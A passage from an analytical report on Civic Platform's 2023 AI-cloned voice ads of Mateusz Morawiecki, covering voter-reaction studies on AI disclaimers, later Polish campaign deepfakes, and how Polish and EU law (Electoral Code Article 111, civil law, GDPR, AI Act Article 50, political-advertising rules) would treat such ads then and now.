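A party has a motive to leave out a label if voters punish it for using AI. Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University tested whether voters do this by showing about a thousand people ads from fictional candidates. Each ad carried Michigan's required label, Florida's or none. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reported that the labels lowered the promoted candidate's ratings for appeal and trustworthiness and made people more willing to flag the ad.

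Babwah Brennen told Marketplace (2024) that the labels hurt the candidates who used AI. Participants already rated the other party's candidates so low that those ratings could hardly fall further, he said, so the penalty came from the candidate's own side. This is a problem for campaigns because, he said, ads persuade few voters to switch parties and do more to mobilise supporters and raise money.

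American political consultants found a similar reaction when they tested a mock ad. They made two versions from the same script, one without AI and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions, and showed each with and without a disclaimer. Viewers recorded their reactions continuously, and their approval of the message fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) added that viewers paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers but were less receptive to the message.

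Learning about deceptive AI use from another source may do a party much less harm. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) studied how people react to such information. An earlier version of the paper describes an experiment with 1,985 people, 497 of whom read examples of campaigns using AI to deceive voters. These readers disapproved of the deception, but the researchers found no sign that reading the examples reduced support for the party involved.

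The two sets of results are compatible. Babwah Brennen's participants knew the invented candidate only from a short ad, so a label could easily change their opinion. People who already support or oppose a real party have many other reasons for their view. Poles who read about the Morawiecki clone in the news were in a similar position to the participants in the second experiment, which suggests that the late disclosure lost Civic Platform few votes. But neither experiment tested a label added after people had watched the ad, so the results can't show whether the party gained by waiting or made things worse by appearing to hide something.

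### AI in later Polish campaigns

AI-generated material appeared again in Poland's 2025 presidential campaign. Supporters of Karol Nawrocki, the eventual winner, shared pictures of his supposed backers that showed signs of AI generation. EDMO's *AI on the Polish Campaign Trail*, which summarises work by Demagog, described AI as "a tool, not a game-changer". The pictures had little in common with Civic Platform's ads, since they showed invented ordinary supporters to flatter a candidate and were shared by supporters rather than by an official campaign account.

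The material that circulated before Kraków's 2026 recall referendum was much nastier. One video portrayed a Civic Coalition councillor, Alicja Szczepańska, as a vulgar alcoholic, and another suggested that a councillor was gay. Police were investigating both. Other clips showed an artificial version of the mayor, Aleksander Miszalski, urging residents to turn out and vote against his removal. The real Miszalski wanted his supporters to boycott the referendum because low turnout could invalidate it, so anyone who followed the fake mayor's advice would have helped the campaign to remove him.

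Dominik Batorski of the University of Warsaw discussed these clips with Radio Kraków. He said that the AI material in the 2023 campaign was a first attempt, still of poor quality, and that such content was becoming normal. He did not say that the 2023 ads had caused the later ones.

The only good evidence of direct imitation is a clip of Tusk's cloned voice, which a governing-coalition MP made in reply during the same campaign. Linking the Kraków videos to Civic Platform would require more evidence, such as a creator who cited the ads or signs that campaigners had become more willing to use clones because a major party had done so. Cheaper and better software is enough to explain the videos, and American campaigns moved in the same direction after an ad that predated the Polish one. On the available evidence, Civic Platform's ads came first in Poland, but nobody has shown that they led others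 to use clones.

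## The legal record: the rules in 2023 and the rules now

In August 2023 no Polish or EU law specifically required a party to label an AI-generated voice. Anyone who wanted to challenge Civic Platform's ads had to use older rules on false campaign claims, personal rights and personal data. An EU labelling duty took effect on 2 August 2026.

### Election-mode cases

The quickest option in 2023 was an election-mode case under Article 111 of the Electoral Code. Borkowska-Minko, in *Postępowanie w „trybie wyborczym” na przykładzie apelacji białostockiej… (2011–2017)*, describes the article as a safeguard against false information influencing how people vote. A candidate, or the official representative of an election committee with an interest in the matter, can apply to a district court when campaign material contains false information. The article covers posters, leaflets, slogans, statements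 and other forms of electioneering, so a campaign video on X qualifies. The court has 24 hours to decide, the losing side has 24 hours to appeal, and the appeal court has another 24 hours to give a final ruling.

Ziobroń (2024) explains in *Political deepfake. Remarks de lege lata and postulates de lege ferenda* that the court can ban the false information, confiscate the material and order a correction, a reply or an apology. The court can also order a payment of up to 100,000 zlotys to a public benefit organisation.

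Civic Coalition won a case of this kind in the same month as the voice ads, over a Law and Justice claim about unemployment under Tusk's government. The correction gave the average rate for February 2013 as 14.4%. Kurier Codzienny Chicago, in a commentary sympathetic to Law and Justice, objected that the rate had been well above 15% in 11 provinces, which suggests that the disputed figure was 15%. The newspaper also claimed that the lawsuit had prompted a great many posts about how bad the job market had been under Civic Platform.

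A court could settle that dispute in a day by comparing one number with official statistics. The voice ad would have been a much harder case, and the outcome would have depended on whether the emails were genuine.

If they were, Law and Justice would have had to argue that the voice itself falsely conveyed that Morawiecki had been recorded saying these things. The ad's invitation to "listen for yourselves" supports that reading. So does Ziobroń's view that "information" covers whatever a recipient understands from a message and did not already know. Civic Platform would have answered that the information in the ad was the content of the emails, which was true, and that the voice was only a way of presenting it. It is hard to say which argument a court would have accepted. Even a victory for Law and Justice would have been narrow, because a statement that software had imitated Morawiecki's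 voice would have corrected the falsehood, and Civic Platform could have gone on publishing the same emails as text.

If somebody had altered the emails, Morawiecki could simply have argued that the ad attributed to him words he had neither spoken nor written. Civic Platform could not have defended itself by saying that it believed the hackers' version, since Article 111 covers false information whether or not the sponsor knew it was false. But the alterations would have been hard to prove. Morawiecki would have had to identify the altered passages within a day or so, and preferably produce the original messages. His government had avoided doing this for two years, and if he had disowned one sentence, people would have taken the others as confirmed.

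Law and Justice therefore had reasons not to sue in either case. A complaint about the voice alone would have raised the question of whether Morawiecki had written the emails, and the unemployment case suggests that a lawsuit can draw a lot of attention to an awkward subject. Ziobroń's article, published the year after the election, does not mention a ruling on the ads, but there may still have been a lawsuit or a complaint to another body.

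Obajtek, whose voice the party also cloned, was not a candidate and could not have brought an election-mode case himself. He would have had to rely on ordinary civil law.

### Personal rights and the case for a new offence

Articles 23 and 24 of the Civil Code protect a person's "personal rights", such as honour, likeness and the secrecy of correspondence. The code does not mention voice, but courts can add to its list. Mirosław Wróblewski, the head of Poland's data protection authority, treated voice as one of these rights in a 2025 letter to the digital minister. Polish copyright law generally requires consent to distribute a person's "image", but it is less clear whether that includes their voice. Dariusz Standerski (2026), a deputy digital minister, told parliament in January 2026 that the culture ministry was still considering whether the law needed to state that it does.

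Genuine emails would have helped Civic Platform under Article 111 but might have hurt it in a personal-rights case, because reading out someone's correspondence can violate its secrecy only if the correspondence is real. The party would have had a good defense, since the messages concerned government business and were already public. But Morawiecki could also have complained about the imitation of his voice, regardless of who wrote the words.

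The main drawback of a civil suit was that a final judgment was very unlikely before the October election. A court can order interim measures, however, as one later did in Dworczyk's case against Tomczyk.

Data protection law offered another possible way to challenge the ads. Wróblewski argued that publishing a deepfake of a real person without a legal basis breaches the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. His office once used an urgent procedure under the regulation to make Meta stop showing certain fake ads in Poland for three months. Those ads used a journalist's real details in invented stories, including one about her death. But a party quoting a prime minister's emails during an election would have had a far better free-speech defence.

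Ziobroń considers the existing remedies inadequate for political deepfakes. She argues that a court cannot recall a video that thousands of people have already shared, and that a correction or apology may attract much less attention than the original. She adds that civil law protects the politician whose voice or face was copied, while the greater harm may be to the fairness of the election. The criminal law covers only some cases. For example, prosecutors can act if a deepfake shows a politician promoting a totalitarian system, but a politician falsely shown as a drug addict has to bring a private prosecution for defamation or insult.

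She therefore drafted a new offence for people who create and distribute "processed visual or audio content" to influence a voter's decision. It would carry up to two years in prison, and prosecution would require a request from the injured party. People who only shared the material would not be liable.

Civic Platform's first ad would fit the wording of Ziobroń's draft offence even if every email was genuine, because the draft does not require the content to be false. Without that requirement, the offence could also cover ordinary editing, since almost every campaign video contains processed sound or pictures and aims to influence voters. Ziobroń says a clear notice that deepfake technology was used would rule out liability, but her draft does not contain that exception. She acknowledges that a criminal law could be paternalistic and open to abuse, and offers the draft as a contribution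 to further discussion.

### The AI Act

When Demagog cited the AI Act in August 2023, it was not yet law. The European Parliament had adopted its negotiating position that June, which probably explains the mistake, but negotiators did not reach a deal until December. The final act is dated 13 June 2024 and was published on 12 July, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the labelling duty in Article 50 started two years later.

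The main duties in the EU's Digital Services Act took effect for X and the other largest platforms on 25 August 2023, the day after the first ad. The act requires these platforms to assess and reduce risks, including risks to elections, and lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one measure they can take. It did not require Civic Platform to label anything.

Under the AI Act, AI-generated or altered images, sound or video are deepfakes if they resemble something real, such as a person or an event, and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Falsely appearing to be either is enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that authenticity concerns whether content is what it purports to be, including how it was made, while truthfulness concerns the facts it conveys. A clone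 of Morawiecki reading his own emails might be truthful, but it would still be an inauthentic recording, so Wypij's argument that the words were Morawiecki's own would not take the ad outside the definition.

Budka's argument that viewers could see the emails would not work well either. The Commission says that misleading one part of the foreseeable audience, such as elderly people or those who know little about AI, may be enough, and it does not judge content by its effect on an average viewer. The sponsor need not have intended to deceive anyone. The examples of deepfakes in the Commission's guidelines include cloned voices of podcast presenters and a video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

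Article 50(4) puts the labelling duty on the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A party that decided to clone an opponent's voice would be the deployer even if a contractor operated the software. If the party only ordered an ad and left the use of AI to an agency, the duty would fall on the agency. Personal, non-professional use is exempt, and so is a platform that only hosts someone else's video.

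The deployer has to disclose, clearly and distinguishably, that the content is artificial, no later than a person's first exposure to it. The Commission applies this to every new viewer, not only the first audience. The notice has to be visible or audible without special tools, so an invisible digital watermark is not enough.

If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly and says the normal rule applies when a work is both informative and creative. Civic Platform presented its ads as revelations of what Morawiecki had really written, so it could hardly claim this lighter treatment. The governing-coalition MP's clip of Tusk confessing to fraud would more plausibly qualify, but it would probably still need some form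 of notice.

The EU changed some of the act's dates in July 2026 through the "digital omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026). It did not postpone the duty on deployers. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the extra time applied only to Article 50(2), which requires providers of generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the output. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while those launching new systems had to comply from August. In a June letter to parliament, Standerski (2026) gave December as the starting date for Article 50(2) without distinguishing between existing and new systems. Both dates have passed.

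The 2023 ads still do not need a label, because the Commission says deepfakes generated before 2 August 2026 are exempt. It encourages people who hold or distribute them to label them anyway.

### The same ads under today's rules

The first ad, as originally posted, would clearly breach the current rules because it convincingly imitated a real person without notifying viewers in the video or the post.

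The clarification that afternoon would not undo the breach. Everyone who had already watched the ad had first seen it without a notice, and anyone who later came across the original post but not the clarification would also see it without one. A late label might reduce a fine, since the authorities can consider how long a breach lasted and whether the offender tried to limit it.

The ad of 25 August, which was labelled in the post but not in the video, is harder to judge. Someone scrolling through X could see the label and the video together, which may be enough. The Commission accepts that deployers can use a platform's own labelling tools for content on that platform if these give a clear and distinguishable notice, so the rule does not always require text inside the video. But the Commission also expects deployers to take proportionate steps to make the label reach their foreseeable audience,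 and a party can easily foresee copies of its campaign video circulating without the original post. A notice inside the video would have been much safer, ideally one that stayed on screen, because the Commission warns that people who start watching later can miss a label shown only at the beginning.

The wording could also be a problem. "Voiceover generated by AI" discloses that some audio is artificial, and Article 50 does not expressly require the sponsor to name the person it imitated. But a notice must also be easy to understand, and this one left it unclear which voice it referred to. Civic Platform would therefore have a respectable defence of the third version as shown to viewers on X, but a weak one where people received the video elsewhere.

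Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national supervisory authority. Fines must be proportionate and can reach €15 million or, for a business, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Commission states that Article 50 does not legalise deepfakes that break other laws, so Morawiecki could still sue over his voice or correspondence even if a party labelled the deepfake correctly.

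### Political advertising and the Polish bills

Regulation (EU) 2024/900 covers political advertising whether or not it was made with AI. Most of its rules have applied since October 2025. It requires disclosure of who sponsored an ad, how much was spent, where the money came from and how the ad was targeted.

On 24 July 2026, replying to a question from the MP Joanna Mucha about AI in political campaigns, Standerski (2026) described political advertising as messages usually distributed for payment. He concluded that the regulation does not cover a deepfake that spreads from the grass roots, outside the paid advertising chain. The definition in Article 3 is broader. It covers messages that are normally provided for payment, through in-house activities, or as part of a political advertising campaign, if they come from a political actor or are designed and likely to influence a vote. A video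 that party staff make and post on the party's account is an in-house activity. Civic Platform's ads would therefore probably count as political advertising today even if the party had paid X nothing to promote them. Standerski's conclusion is more convincing for a clone that a private supporter makes and posts for free.

Not every duty applies to an ad that meets the definition, though. The regulation places the duties to label ads and publish their details mainly on businesses that provide advertising services, and a party that posts for free on its own account may not be using one. The disclosures also would not have solved the problem with the 2023 ads, which was that viewers weren't told the voice was fake. Everyone could already see that Civic Platform had published them.

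Standerski also wrote that the government was not preparing a separate, comprehensive law on AI in political communication. In his view, EU law already covers the subject, and Poland's task is to enforce it. By the date of his letter, the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, had passed a government act on AI systems after considering Senate amendments. The draft Standerski described in January would create a Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence, which could inspect AI users and impose fines.

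The Sejm had sent a Senate bill on political advertising, number 2769, for a first reading on 2 July. The bill would make the National Electoral Commission the only authority supervising compliance with Regulation 2024/900 during election campaigns. The digital ministry supported it.

Two other bills, 2693 and 2694, reached the Sejm on 9 June and would implement the Digital Services Act. Parliament had passed an earlier act on the same subject in December 2025, which was awaiting the president's signature when Standerski wrote his January letter. The new bills would let prosecutors, the police and users of online services, among others, request an order blocking illegal content. The request would go to the telecoms regulator or the broadcasting regulator, depending on the type of service.

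This procedure would do little against an ad like Civic Platform's, because it covers only material that may amount to one of a list of crimes, such as fraud or harmful impersonation. Morawiecki might argue impersonation, but a party quoting emails that are probably genuine would have a strong defence. Standerski acknowledged that the procedure would not cover material that misleads people or infringes personal rights without being criminal, and referred its targets to the civil courts. He did not mention Article 111, under which a candidate could still get the fastest ruling if the ad contained false information.
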